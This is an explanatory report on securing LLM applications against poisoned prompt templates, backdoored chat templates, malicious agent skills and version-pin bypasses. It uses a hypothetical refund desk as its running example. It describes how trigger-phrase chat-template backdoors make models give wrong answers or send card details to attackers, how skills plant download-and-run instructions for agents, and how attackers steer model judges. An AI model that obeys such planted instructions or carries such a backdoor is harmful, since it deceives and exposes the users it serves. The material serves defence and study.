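LangChain said the flaw was limited to public sharing and did not affect its core platform, enterprise deployments or private agents. According to the same statement, quoted in BeyondMachines' *LangChain patches vulnerability called "AgentSmith" that exposed API Keys*, the flaw affected only people who chose to use malicious public prompts, "a small subset of our user base". Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data* and Alger's *Vulnerability in Public Repository Could Enable Hijacked LLM Responses* (2025) both report that neither company found evidence of an actual attack.

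The statement is reasonable about who was at risk, because a person had to run a malicious agent before anything leaked. It is less convincing about private agents, since a private copy of a malicious public agent would have the same server setting. The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring, because victims had no sign that anyone was intercepting their traffic.

AgentSmith and CVE-2026-45134 both depended on a shared file that could set the model's address. The 2024 warnings helped people viewing a web page, but the refund desk's program fetches its template without anyone opening that page. Programs like it got an equivalent safeguard only about 18 months later. AgentSmith's higher score is therefore not a reliable measure of which flaw matters more to the desk.

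### Template engines

Once the software has rebuilt the template, a program called a template engine puts values into the slots. Engines differ in how much the template's author can make them do.

The simplest kind replaces `{policy}` with a piece of text and does nothing else. Python's format strings, which LangChain calls f-string templates, look like this but can do more. A slot such as `{message.sender}` looks up one property of an object, and square brackets pick an item from a list or a table. Mustache is a "logic-less" format, which means that it can look up values and repeat a passage for each item in a list but has no general programming commands. Jinja2 is close to a full programming language, with conditions, loops and reusable blocks. A Jinja2 version of part of the refund template could lay out the examples itself and omit the heading when there are none:

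```
{% if examples %}
Earlier requests, each with the desk's decision:
{% for e in examples %}
Request: {{ e.request }}   Decision: {{ e.decision }}
{% endfor %}
{% endif %}
```

This is convenient, but it gives the template's author access to the whole record `e`. If the record also holds the customer's email address, a template containing `{{ e.email }}` would copy the address into the prompt. According to OSV, Jinja2 templates can also run arbitrary Python code.

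In November 2025, LangChain disclosed a vulnerability, CVE-2025-65106, that affected all three formats. Its advisory, available as CIRCL's *GHSA-6qv9-48xg-fc7f* (2025) from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, explains that an attacker who wrote a template could move from one property to the next until they reached Python's internal data. That data could include environment variables, depending on what the application put in the slots. Plain text values, which applications usually use, exposed little, but chat messages stored as objects were much riskier. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65106* (2025) rates the severity at 8.2, while INCIBE's *CVE-2025-65106* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates it at 8.3 under a newer version of the scoring system.

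The flaw affected only applications that took the template itself from an untrusted source. Users who could supply only the values could not exploit it. Using a public prompt library creates this risk because a stranger writes the template and the application fills it with its own data.

LangChain fixed each format differently. F-string templates now accept only simple slot names, without dots or brackets. Mustache templates can look inside basic lists and tables but not other objects. For Jinja2, LangChain at first blocked all access to properties, but that broke existing templates. According to CIRCL's copy of the advisory, the company restored the old behaviour in version 1.1.3 of the package. LangChain now relies on developers to use Jinja2 only for templates they trust.

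The f-string check was incomplete. According to OSV's *GHSA-926x-3r5x-gfhw* (April 2026, severity 5.3), two template classes skipped it, including one for images. An attacker could also hide one slot inside another slot's formatting instructions, which the check didn't cover. LangChain closed both gaps. It considers serious harm uncommon, because applications that let users write templates tend to fill them with simple values, while those that use richer objects tend to write their own templates.

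The refund desk can avoid depending on such checks by converting every value to plain text before filling the template. A hostile expression could still pass the check, but it would have no customer record to search.

### Backdoors in the chat template

The chat template then labels each part of the finished prompt as coming from the system, the user or the model. If the refund desk uses a hosted model, the provider normally handles this formatting. If it runs an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download), the chat template comes with the model, often from a third party who has compressed the original to run on cheaper hardware. The chat template is usually a Jinja2 program, and it runs on every request.

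Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, studied what happens when a distributor changes that program and leaves the model alone. Their backdoored template looks for a trigger phrase in the user's latest message. If T is the original template, m the conversation, τ the trigger and π the attacker's hidden instruction, the altered template T′ produces

T′(m) = π ⊕ T(m) if the latest user message contains τ, and T′(m) = T(m) otherwise,

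where ⊕ again means joining texts. The hidden instruction goes ahead of the operator's own system instructions. Without the trigger, the model receives exactly the same text as before, so ordinary tests can't detect the change.

The researchers tested 18 open-weight models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. They compared the clean and altered templates, each with and without the trigger, using 500 factual questions per condition. The hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the clean template and no trigger, and 14.8% with both the altered template and the trigger. In the other two conditions, it stayed within about 2 points of the 89.6% baseline. In a second test, the hidden instruction told models to include a web address of the attacker's choice. They did so in about 90% of responses when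 the address was in plain view, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when it was encoded.

Three of the models gave similar results on four inference engines, the programs that run a downloaded model. This is expected, because each engine runs the template before the model receives the prompt.

The attack also worked on agents, though less evenly. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the agent carried out the attacker's task in 68.9% of triggered runs with GPT-OSS-20B, 60.9% with Mistral-8B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B often focused on the user's task while reasoning, or ran out of space before it finished. Fogel and colleagues don't regard this as a safety feature, although the attack failed in most of that model's triggered runs.

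Common defences against prompt injection did little because they protect the model from text in messages and documents, but the hidden instruction arrives with the system's own text. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, attacks on Mistral-8B succeeded 83.0% of the time with no defence and 78.7% when markers separated untrusted text. A written warning to the model reduced the rate to 36.2%, but the agent then failed all of its ordinary tasks.

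Fogel and colleagues also tested two widely used agents in a few runs. A shopping agent sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered runs, then completed the purchase as usual. In all five of its triggered runs, a coding agent added an outside script to the web application it was building. Neither agent did these things in the runs without a trigger.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide independent support in *BadTemplate*. They used the chat template to hide a classification rule in the system prompt, with a single word or a whole sentence as the trigger. They tested six open and three closed models on five datasets and report a best-case success rate of 100%. The closed models' results show at most that these models obey such an instruction once they receive it, because an outsider normally can't replace a hosted model's chat template.

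Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, did not flag either team's altered templates. Its scanners look for malware and unsafe code, and a backdoored chat template contains only ordinary Jinja2. Running the template in a sandbox, which stops it from reaching the rest of the computer, doesn't help either, because the template does its damage by adding a few sentences to the prompt. When Wang and colleagues asked a language model to judge the templates, it caught only a small fraction of the malicious ones.

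Chat templates are at least readable, unlike a model's weights. Fogel and colleagues recommend extracting the template from a downloaded file and comparing it line by line with the original developer's version. Many organisations change their templates for good reasons, so a site that ran this comparison on every upload would raise many false alarms. The refund desk would have less trouble because it knows which changes it made. Fogel and colleagues also describe a scanner that looks for a combination of suspicious features. They say it would have flagged both poisoned files they examined, but this is weak evidence because they designed the scanner with those files in mind. They also acknowledge that an attacker could disguise the pattern.

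### Loading only text and named slots

The refund desk needs very little from its public template. It needs the wording and the positions of two slots, and it can supply everything else itself. A safe loader enforces that division, and in outline it takes five lines:

```
file = parse_as_plain_data(download(template, commit))
require: the fields in file are exactly "text" and "slots"
require: the slots in file.text are exactly "policy" and "examples"
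prompt = fill_once(file.text, as_text(policy), as_text(examples))
send(prompt, our_model, our_address, our_key)
```

The first line reads the file as text, numbers and lists, and never creates an object from it, which removes the step that CVE-2026-45134 depended on. The second line is an allow-list of what the loader accepts, and everything else is rejected. The loader should refuse a file with extra fields instead of silently dropping them, because a person should review a text template that suddenly includes a model address.

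The third line stops the template from using data it doesn't need. If a new version contains a slot called `{customer_address}`, the loader rejects it, even if the application has that value. Requiring exact names also rules out the dots, brackets and nested slots that caused the f-string flaws. The last line takes the model's name, address and key from the desk's own settings, so a template can't change where the request goes.

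The fourth line fills the template once, with plain text. Suppose a partner's example contains the characters `{policy}`. If the software inserts the examples first and then searches the result for more slots, it will put the company's policy inside the partner's example. With a single pass, the software treats those characters as ordinary text. Software that has to process text more than once must escape it by rewriting special characters so that the template engine doesn't act on them.

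The markers around examples need the same care. If the desk wraps each example in tags, a partner could write a closing tag halfway through an example, and the rest would appear to come from the desk. The desk can prevent this by escaping angle brackets in customers' and partners' text. It should also neutralise any imitation of the chat template's role markers. Fogel and colleagues cite earlier work, *ChatInject*, in which injected text succeeded more often when it copied those markers. Escaping preserves the boundaries between parts of the prompt, but the model still reads what is inside them, including any plainly worded command or wrong refund decision. Escaping also doesn't remove a harmful sentence from the template itself, so someone has to review the template's wording.

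For a single template, the desk could skip the loader and paste the wording into its own code. LangChain's advisory on CVE-2025-65106 notes that many chat applications don't need templates at all, because developers can build the messages directly.

The main drawback of a text-only loader is that templates become less portable. A publisher may have tuned the template's wording for a particular model and temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. The desk has to copy those settings by hand and test the result. It could add temperature to the allow-list as a number within a fixed range, since a number can't redirect traffic. Model names are harder to accept safely, because a template could switch the desk to a more expensive model or one it has never tested.

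The desk also loses conditions and loops. Its own code would have to join the examples and leave out the heading when there are none, which the Jinja2 version did inside the template. That takes only a few lines for one template, but it takes more effort for a company with hundreds, as LangChain found when its restrictions on Jinja2 broke its users' work. Such a company could keep Jinja2 for templates its own staff write and require plain slots in outside templates. But someone would then have to convert each outside template that uses loops, and convert it again whenever its author changed it.

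## Vetting an item before it is admitted

A text-only loader keeps a stranger's settings out of the refund desk's software, but the stranger's wording still reaches the model, so someone has to judge the content of a template or worked example before the desk admits it. Developers can read the text, run it through a rule-based scanner, use a language model to assess it, or try the item in a sandbox. They can also test how adding the item changes the application's behaviour.

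Most of the field evidence on these methods comes from agent skills.

### How common malicious skills are

Published estimates of how many skills are harmful range from about one in 300 to one in six. The low figure comes from the security company ESET, which flagged more than 3,000 of roughly 900,000 skills as malicious and about 25,000 as suspicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026). The high figure comes from Bitdefender, which found harmful behaviour in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first week of February 2026, according to 01net's *Skills AI malevole*.

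A few prolific attackers probably explain much of the gap. The security company Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, and 335 of them seemed to come from a single campaign, according to iTnews' *Under malware threat, runaway AI agent project OpenClaw turns to Google's VirusTotal*. Excluding that campaign's skills, 6 of the remaining 2,522 (0.2%) were malicious, which is close to ESET's rate.

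The share of items counted as bad also depends on the definition used. Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and found a critical problem in 534 of them (13.4%), but its human reviewers confirmed malicious content in only 76 (1.9%). False alarms don't explain the whole difference, because a careless author can publish a dangerous skill without meaning any harm.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components, including agent skills, between July and October 2026. Of the skills it flagged, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (misleading text about a tool), 44% told agents to send data out, and none ran code on installation. These percentages suggest that a check for malicious code alone would miss much of the harm, though they don't show how common bad skills are. Ox Security and the other companies above sell security services, so they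 benefit when customers take the threat seriously.

### Human review of the raw text

A human reviewer needs the raw files, including any scripts, because a formatted web page may not show everything the model will read. People are good at noticing when an item's requests don't fit its purpose, such as a weather skill that requests a password. This check takes a minute or two for the refund desk's four-line template.

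Longer items are harder to vet. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026), a series of posts by Google's malware-scanning service, describes a skill for checking the odds on prediction markets. The attacker had hidden one harmful call in an innocently named function, among more than 460 lines of well-structured, working code. Human reviewers can also miss text that is invisible on screen, although a basic scanner can catch it, as Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* demonstrates. In October, VirusTotal, which also sells security services, published a third part of the series, based on an analysis of 35,878 submitted skills, and a separate post on hidden instructions, *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026). Submitted skills are not a random sample, so the analysis can't establish how common malicious skills are in marketplaces.

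The harmful part may not be in the files. ESET describes skills that looked benign and whose harmful purpose became clear only two or three stages later, after they downloaded something else. A reviewer therefore has to follow every link and download, which can turn a few minutes of reading into hours. An approval also covers only the version reviewed. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers have added malicious code to skills after the skills had accumulated downloads.

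Reviewers also have to clear the false alarms that other methods produce, so their available hours limit how many alarms a marketplace can handle.

### Rule-based scanning

A rule-based scanner checks an item's files against a list of fixed patterns, such as hashes of known malware, commands that download and run a program, passwords left in code, and invisible characters. The scanner is fast, gives the same result every time, and can show which line triggered an alarm.

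Virus signature scanning can miss harmful instructions because an attacker can phrase them in many ordinary ways. OpenClaw warned that a malicious request in natural language won't match a virus signature, according to iTnews. VirusTotal found a skill called "Yahoo Finance" that no antivirus engine flagged. It contained almost no code, but its setup instructions told users to download and run a program from an untrusted source.

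Looking up hashes in a malware database also fails when nobody has submitted the file. In November 2026, the security company AIR Security reported a campaign that copied popular skills and added a password stealer for Windows. One of the copies was still on Skills.sh on November 26 with a "pass" from three separate scans, and nobody had submitted the malicious files to VirusTotal, according to IT之家's *速查：专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷*.

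In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared three methods on the same skills: Cisco's scanner, which applies fixed rules and has an optional language-model stage; a language model simply asked whether each skill was malicious; and SkillDetonate, a sandbox they built at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The detection and false-alarm figures below are for skills in their original form.

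| Method | Real malicious skills detected | Synthetic attacks detected | Harmless skills flagged | Average time per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner | 98.6% | 64.0% | 2% | 21 s |
| Model judge | 84.1% | 55.3% | 0% | 38 s |
| SkillDetonate | 87.6% | 98.0% | 2% | 153 s |

Cisco's scanner did best on the real skills, probably because many of them reuse commands and addresses that its rules already cover. It did much worse on the synthetic attacks, which researchers had made by injecting instructions into skills. Its detection rate on the real skills also fell to about 10% when Ji and colleagues disguised them. A rule-based scan is therefore an easy way to reject known malware, but a pass is weak evidence that a skill is safe if the attacker has prepared for the scan.

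### A classifier or language model as judge

A model judge receives the item's text and a description of what to look for, and returns a verdict. A classifier, a smaller model trained to sort text into categories such as harmless and harmful, can do the same job with less compute but usually gives only a score. Both can assess a sentence by its meaning, even when it matches no fixed pattern.

VirusTotal's judge uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It reads a skill's instructions, then any scripts they refer to, and summarises what the skill does, regardless of its description. VirusTotal caught the "Yahoo Finance" skill this way. The skill was one of 314 malicious skills it found from the same publisher.

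ClawHub now uses this judge to screen skills. It automatically approves those the judge rates as harmless, puts a warning label on suspicious ones, and blocks malicious ones, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*. ClawHub also rescans every active skill daily, which is useful because a better judge may detect something an earlier one missed.

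A model judge has to read text that the attacker wrote, so the attacker can try to steer its verdict. The judge in Ji and colleagues' test caught just over half of the synthetic attacks, so a gate that relies on such a judge needs other controls behind it. The Decoder reports that VirusTotal's software can't catch targeted prompt injection, but given Ji and colleagues' result, that is too strong a claim to make about model judges in general.

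That judge raised no false alarms on harmless skills in their original form, but its average false-alarm rate rose to 14% once the test included disguised versions. Developers can also combine judges with rules. *Technical Report* (2026) describes Snyk's scanner as a set of customised model judges and fixed rules, covering eight kinds of threat. Using several methods can catch more attacks, but it also produces more false alarms if any one method can raise an alarm.

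### A trial run in a sandbox

In a sandbox trial, an agent runs the skill on a computer cut off from anything valuable while other software records what happens. The verdict depends on what the skill causes the agent to do. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) describes a sandbox that records the agent's actions, the programs it starts, its network traffic and its changes to files. The sandbox also records the actions it blocks, so a failed attack can still count as evidence.

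When the agent tries to read a sensitive file, such as a login key, SkillDetonate's sandbox returns a unique marker in place of the real contents. It then tracks the marker through the agent's text, other files and other programs. If data carrying the marker goes to an address that isn't on an approved list, SkillDetonate reports a leak. It also reports a skill that writes outside its permitted folders or installs a program from an untrusted source.

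Following the marker reduces false alarms, because harmless skills also read sensitive files. When Ji and colleagues turned this tracking off, the false alarm rate rose from 2% to 16%, while detection barely changed.

Across original and disguised versions, SkillDetonate detected 96.7% of the synthetic attacks and 87.3% of the real malicious skills. It raised false alarms on 3 of 150 harmless skills (2%), but with so few samples the true rate could easily be twice as high. The synthetic set left out attacks that work by persuading a person, such as the setup instructions in the "Yahoo Finance" skill.

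SkillDetonate's 87.3% detection rate needs a similar caution because it covers only 622 of 703 real malicious skills, those whose harmful effect Ji and colleagues could reproduce on a single Linux system. They treat the result as a lower bound, but a marketplace can't leave out skills that don't suit its sandbox. If SkillDetonate missed all 81 excluded skills, its detection rate would be about 77%.

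Most of the misses happened because the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't carry it out. Others involved a missing account or a server that had gone offline, and a few runs exceeded the 15-minute limit. A skill that is harmless with the test agent may still work against a more obedient one. An attacker can also write a skill that behaves well when it detects a sandbox. *The Devil Wears Markdown* therefore warns that a run without malicious actions isn't enough to call a skill benign.

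When malicious skills are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. If one skill in 300 is malicious, as in ESET's count, a batch of 10,000 contains about 33 malicious skills. SkillDetonate, at its measured rates, would catch 29 of these and flag about 199 harmless skills, so only one alarm in eight would be real. A human reviewer would have to separate the real alarms from the false ones.

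Running many skills in a sandbox also takes a long time. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) describes how Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills but ran only the 4,287 that a static scan had marked as suspicious. At 153 seconds each, the full collection would take one machine 174 days, compared with less than 8 days for the smaller group. However, a skill that passes the static scan never reaches the sandbox. A company that installs a few dozen skills can run them all. Zenity (2026), another security vendor, launched a free service for this in August.

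The desk can vet a worked refund example by checking whether adding it changes the model's decisions. A sandbox is of little use here because the example contains no program to run and no file to steal.

### Testing behaviour with and without the item

A behavioural test measures how an item changes the application's output. The developer sets aside requests that the item's author has never seen, runs them without the item, then runs them again with it, keeping the model, settings and other instructions the same. The developer then compares how many answers were right in each run and how often the application did something it shouldn't have.

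Both comparisons are necessary because malicious skills often do their advertised job. VirusTotal describes a weather skill whose sample command displayed the weather in London, then tried to give the attacker permanent access to the machine. A test that checked only the weather report would have passed the skill. For the refund desk, unwanted actions might include approving a claim above the staff limit, revealing another customer's details, or failing to escalate a case that the rules reserve for a person.

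A clean result limits how common such actions can be, but it doesn't rule them out. If an action occurs independently with probability p on each request, the chance of never seeing it in n requests is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the desk could be fairly confident that the action occurs in less than 1% of similar requests. This estimate doesn't cover requests containing an attacker's trigger phrase, which the test set would almost certainly lack.

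### Why a wrong example can look normal

Suppose a partner submits this example: "The customer wants to return an unopened kettle 20 days after delivery. Decision: refuse. The return period has ended." The example is correct if the retailer allows 14 days for returns, but if it allows 30, the example is wrong and will teach the model to refuse valid claims.

If an example is correct under one policy and wrong under another, a scanner or judge that is given only the text must return the same verdict for both, so it will be mistaken under one of them. Stricter rules or a more capable model can't solve this, because whether the example is wrong depends on the policy. The same limit applies to false facts in an agent's memory. One screening pipeline, covered later with the retrieval controls, refused none of 360 false memories.

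A model judge could do better if the desk also gave it the current policy and asked it to decide each case before seeing the partner's answer. Staff could then start with the cases where the judge and the partner disagree. This would catch the kettle example, but not a mistake about a local practice the policy leaves out.

A subject expert can supply that missing knowledge. Someone who handles refunds knows how staff treat chipped enamel, and can check whether the policy has changed since the decision and whether the order ever existed. An expert can also review the batch as a whole. A partner might bias the model towards refusing by submitting only refusals, even if each one is genuine and correct. Reviewing the examples one at a time would reveal no fault, but an expert looking at the full set would notice that it contains no approvals.

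### Vetting the 50 partner examples

Suppose an expert needs six minutes per example to read the request, decide it without seeing the stored answer, and check the order and the policy. Reviewing all 50 partner examples would take five hours. Reviewing the full pool of 1,000 would take 100 hours, so it makes sense to concentrate on the examples that staff didn't write.

The review won't catch everything. If 10 of the 50 are wrong and the expert catches 90% of them, one will probably remain. A second reviewer would need another five hours and might catch it, unless both reviewers misread an unclear policy.

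The desk can then test whether the partner examples change its refund rate. It should run the same past requests both ways, because only requests whose outcome changes carry information about the shift. Let a be the share of requests that go from "approve" to another decision when the partner examples are available, and b the share that move the other way. The approval rate falls by a − b, and the number of requests needed is roughly

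n = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × (a + b) / (a − b)<sup>2</sup>.

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real shift of that size. Suppose 2% of decisions move towards approval through random variation in the model's answers, and 7% move away from it. The approval rate falls by 5 points, and

n = 7.84 × 0.09 / 0.05<sup>2</sup> ≈ 283.

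If the desk instead used different requests for the two runs, ordinary differences between customers would hide the effect. With approval rates p without the partner examples and q with them, each group would need

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)<sup>2</sup>.

The table assumes that the desk normally approves 60% of requests and keeps b at 2%.

| Fall in approval rate | Same requests run both ways | Different requests, per group |
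|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 110 | 385 |
| 5 points | 283 | 1,529 |
| 2 points | 1,176 | 9,479 |

The desk should test only requests that retrieve a partner example. If only one request in ten does so, a 5-point fall among those requests is just half a point across all requests. With the same random variation, the desk would need more than 14,000 requests to detect it. Six requests for each of the 50 partner examples would make 300, enough to detect a 5-point fall across the batch.

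A single bad example could still escape this test. If it affects only its own six requests, it can lower the approval rate by at most 2 points, even if it changes every decision. The desk should therefore also read the decisions that changed. With a at 7% and b at 2%, about 27 decisions would change, and an expert would need another 2.7 hours to read them. Reading them would also show whether a shift is harmful, since a partner's examples might correct a mistake the desk had been making for years.

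The review and follow-up together take about one working day for 50 examples, and the desk might have to repeat that work each time a partner with a live feed sends new ones.

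## Fixing versions and proving who published them

The refund desk's reviewers approve a template, but the desk's software may later load different text. The publisher, or anyone who breaks into the publisher's account, can replace the template after the review. To avoid loading a replacement, the desk has to record exactly what it approved and refuse anything else. It needs other tools to check who published the template.

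### Tags, commits, hashes, signatures and attestations

Code that uses a movable tag such as "production" gets whichever version the publisher has currently assigned to that tag, even if the desk's staff haven't read it.

A commit identifier names one saved state of a repository. In Git, the version-control system that GitHub uses, the identifier is a hash computed from the repository's files, the previous commit's identifier, and details such as the author and date, so changing a word in any file produces a new identifier. However, software that requests a commit may receive something else, so it has to check what arrived.

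A content hash covers the item itself. The desk runs the template's bytes b through a hash function H, usually SHA-256, and stores the result. When the software later downloads bytes b′, it accepts them only if

H(b′) = H(b).

To get a different template past this check, an attacker would need one with the same hash. Finding one by trial and error would take about 2<sup>256</sup> attempts, which is far beyond any computer. Git's usual 40-character identifiers come from an older function, SHA-1. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so it's worth storing a SHA-256 hash as well.

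The desk should compute the template's hash itself on the day of the review and keep it in its own repository. If the library supplies both the template and the hash, someone who alters the template can also replace the hash to match.

To sign a template, the publisher combines its hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key signed those exact bytes, but the desk still has to find out who that holder is. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026), the security company Island found about 7,600 malicious repositories, and one of the accounts behind them had a name one character away from a known developer's. The account's owner could have signed the malware with their own key, and the signature would have been valid. An attacker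 can also supply an old, properly signed version of a template that contains a flaw the publisher has since fixed.

An attestation is a signed statement about an item identified by its hash. A build service might attest that it made a file from a particular commit, or a reviewer might attest that they tested a template with a particular model. The desk can check who made the statement and which file it concerns, but must still decide whether to believe it.

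| Record | What the desk can conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Movable tag | The publisher currently offers this version | The version may change at any time |
| Commit identifier | The software asked for this version | It may have received another |
| Content hash | The bytes match those the desk recorded | The recorded bytes may have been bad |
| Signature | The holder of this key signed these bytes | The key may be stolen, the publisher an impostor or the version outdated |
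| Attestation | This signer made this claim about these bytes | The claim may be false or misleading |

None of these records shows that the content is good, since a template that has been pinned, signed and attested can still contain an instruction to refuse every valid claim.

### The refund template in a lock file

A lock file lists the exact version of each outside item that an application uses. The desk's entry might look like this, with invented values and shortened hashes:

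```
template:     refund-decision
source:       public prompt library
commit:       4e1b07...
sha256:       9c41d2...
approved by:  two members of the refund team, 14 September
tested with:  exact model version, 300 past requests
```

In October, the publisher changes one word in the template's last line:

```
- Reply "approve", "refuse" or "escalate", with a two-sentence reason.
+ Reply "approve", "refuse" or "defer", with a two-sentence reason.
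```

If the desk's software fetches the template by commit, it keeps getting the old text. If it fetches whatever is tagged "production" and checks nothing, it starts using the new text as soon as the publisher moves the tag. If it fetches by tag and compares the text's hash with the approved one, the mismatch makes the load fail. The software should then alert someone and continue with a stored copy of the approved text, because otherwise a stranger's edit could stop the desk from processing refunds.

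A member of staff now reviews the difference. The new word, "defer", may work well in the publisher's application, but the desk's software passes a case to a person only when the model replies "escalate", so the cases that most need human judgement might sit unread. Nothing about the word would trigger a scanner. The reviewer can reject the change, or adapt the software, rerun the tests and put the new hash in the lock file.

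This is why approval has to apply to exact content. If the desk had recorded only that "refund-decision" was an approved template, that approval would have covered "defer" too. An exemption for small edits would also have allowed it.

The hash should cover everything the loader accepts, including the slot names and any permitted settings. Some libraries reorder fields or change line endings when they export a file, which changes the hash but not the meaning. The desk can avoid these false alarms by converting the file to a fixed layout before hashing it, as long as the conversion keeps every character the model will read. It should also require a second person to approve edits to the lock file, so that one person can't change both the template and its hash.

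### Skills that changed after people installed them

Approving a skill by name is risky because its publisher can build a following before adding anything harmful. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* documents a campaign that used this method on the Skills.sh marketplace in July 2026.

On July 2, the attacker set up a GitHub organisation called "getpaperclipai", imitating the real "paperclipai", and copied the whole repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool. By July 5, Skills.sh showed 2,264 installs for one of the copied skills, and the skill files were still identical to the originals. On July 6, the attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the repository but left the skills' setup documents clean until July 11, when a new setup document appeared in seven places with instructions for agents to download a program from the attacker's server, run it and delete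 it. The program searched the computer for passwords and keys and sent what it found to the attacker.

On the day they turned malicious, the skills ranked eighth on the marketplace's trending list, with 46,600 installs across six of them. By August 2, install counts for the whole family totaled more than 1.7 million. Zenity Labs warns that these counts don't represent unique users and that it doesn't know how many people the attack affected.

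Someone who had reviewed and pinned the skills on July 5 would have kept the clean version. Before updating, they would have seen a new file with a command that downloaded and ran a program without checking the server's security certificate, which does not look like a routine edit. Someone who first installed the skills on July 12 and pinned them without reading them would have kept the malicious version.

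The pin also has to cover every file. The main skill files described legitimate tasks, and the malicious command was in the setup document, which an agent opened only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Some skills contained no malicious command but sent the agent to another skill that led to it.

The same attacker also tried PyPI, the main public library for Python software, with a package called "paperclip-ai". Its public source code looked harmless, but the automated workflow that published the package ignored that code and sent PyPI a file the attacker had uploaded by hand. An attestation that this workflow had published this file would have been true, but it would have misled anyone who checked the package by reading the source code. To be useful here, an attestation would have to come from a build service the publisher couldn't override, and state that the service had built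 the file from that source.

Researchers spotted the package within an hour, but the malicious skills stayed on Skills.sh for about three weeks. GitHub and Vercel, which runs the marketplace, removed them within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs.

### A reviewed skill with a changing link

Pinning every file fails if the files direct the agent to instructions hosted elsewhere. The security company AIR demonstrated this in June 2026 with a skill called "brand-landingpage", advertised as a way to build a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool.

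The skill told the agent to treat the Stitch documentation as "the ground truth", install anything that was missing and spare the user the technical details. The documentation links at the end of the file led to a domain that AIR owned. The skill contained no malicious command, and Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, points out that each instruction would be good practice in a legitimate skill for a new tool. Only the address was wrong, and a reviewer would have needed to know where Google keeps its documentation to notice.

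At first, AIR's link led to the genuine Stitch documentation. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those built into Skills.sh, examined the submitted files and passed them, according to The Hacker News (2026). AIR also got the skill into a collection with about 36,000 GitHub stars, which made it look popular, and advertised it on Instagram. After people installed it, AIR replaced the page behind the link with one containing instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address.

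AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, but The Hacker News cautions that nobody has confirmed this figure and that AIR was launching its own skill marketplace. The method works regardless of the number. The skill's files stayed the same when AIR swapped the page, so a hash check would have passed before and after the swap.

Links in a skill can also become harmful when its author means no harm. Manifold Security found 349 agent skills that cited placeholder domains (dummy addresses used in sample text) that were redirecting visitors to scams. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that about 359,000 files on GitHub also cited such domains.

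There are two ways to close this gap. The first is to pin everything the item fetches. For AIR's skill, a developer would save the documentation page alongside the skill, point the link at the saved copy and include that copy in the hash. Any software the agent installs by following the page would need an exact version and a hash, and so would its dependencies. The developer would also have to remove the skill's instruction to use the latest version of Stitch's development kit, because "latest" is another movable tag.

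The second is to block fetching by running the skill without network access, or to limit it to a short list of addresses. A listed address is still a risk if the agent takes instructions from it. Red Hat (2026) makes this point about plug-ins that connect an agent to an outside server. The plug-in's owner can pin the server's address, but whoever runs the server can change what it returns without a commit or a review.

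Some tasks need live information that can't be pinned in advance, such as whether a parcel has arrived. The desk's own software should fetch this from a fixed source and pass the model only the fields it needs. The refund template is simpler because it contains no links. If a new version added an instruction to consult a policy on a website, the hash check would block that version, and the reviewer would see the address when comparing it with the old one.

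### Plugin4Shell

AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on September 17, 2026, describes how an attacker could bypass version pins in four widely used coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. These agents install plugins from marketplaces that review a plugin and pin it to one commit. AIR found that the agents requested the pinned commit but didn't check whether they had received it.

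In Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, the attack takes advantage of how Git handles names:

1. The attacker publishes a harmless plugin or takes over the repository of an existing one. The marketplace reviews a commit and pins it.
2. The attacker creates a branch, which is a movable name for a line of work, and names it with the pinned commit's 40 characters. They point the branch at malicious code and make it the repository's default.
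3. The agent asks Git for those 40 characters. When a name fits both a branch and a commit, Git chooses the branch, as Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains.
4. The agent installs the malicious code and reports that it has installed the pinned commit.

Gemini CLI fetched the right commit but then referred to it by Git's temporary name for it, FETCH_HEAD. An attacker could name the default branch FETCH_HEAD and have the agent load that branch instead.

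Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so the attack could deliver malicious code without any user action when a marketplace moved its pin to a newer commit, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026).

The fix is to compare the result with the request. In outline:

```
git checkout PIN
actual = git rev-parse HEAD
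if actual is not PIN: stop
```

The second line gets the identifier of the commit Git has actually loaded. This check has to run inside the agent because Git resolves the name there. A marketplace can help by accepting plugins only from hosts that ban branch names resembling commit identifiers, but AIR notes that this doesn't stop the attack on Gemini CLI.

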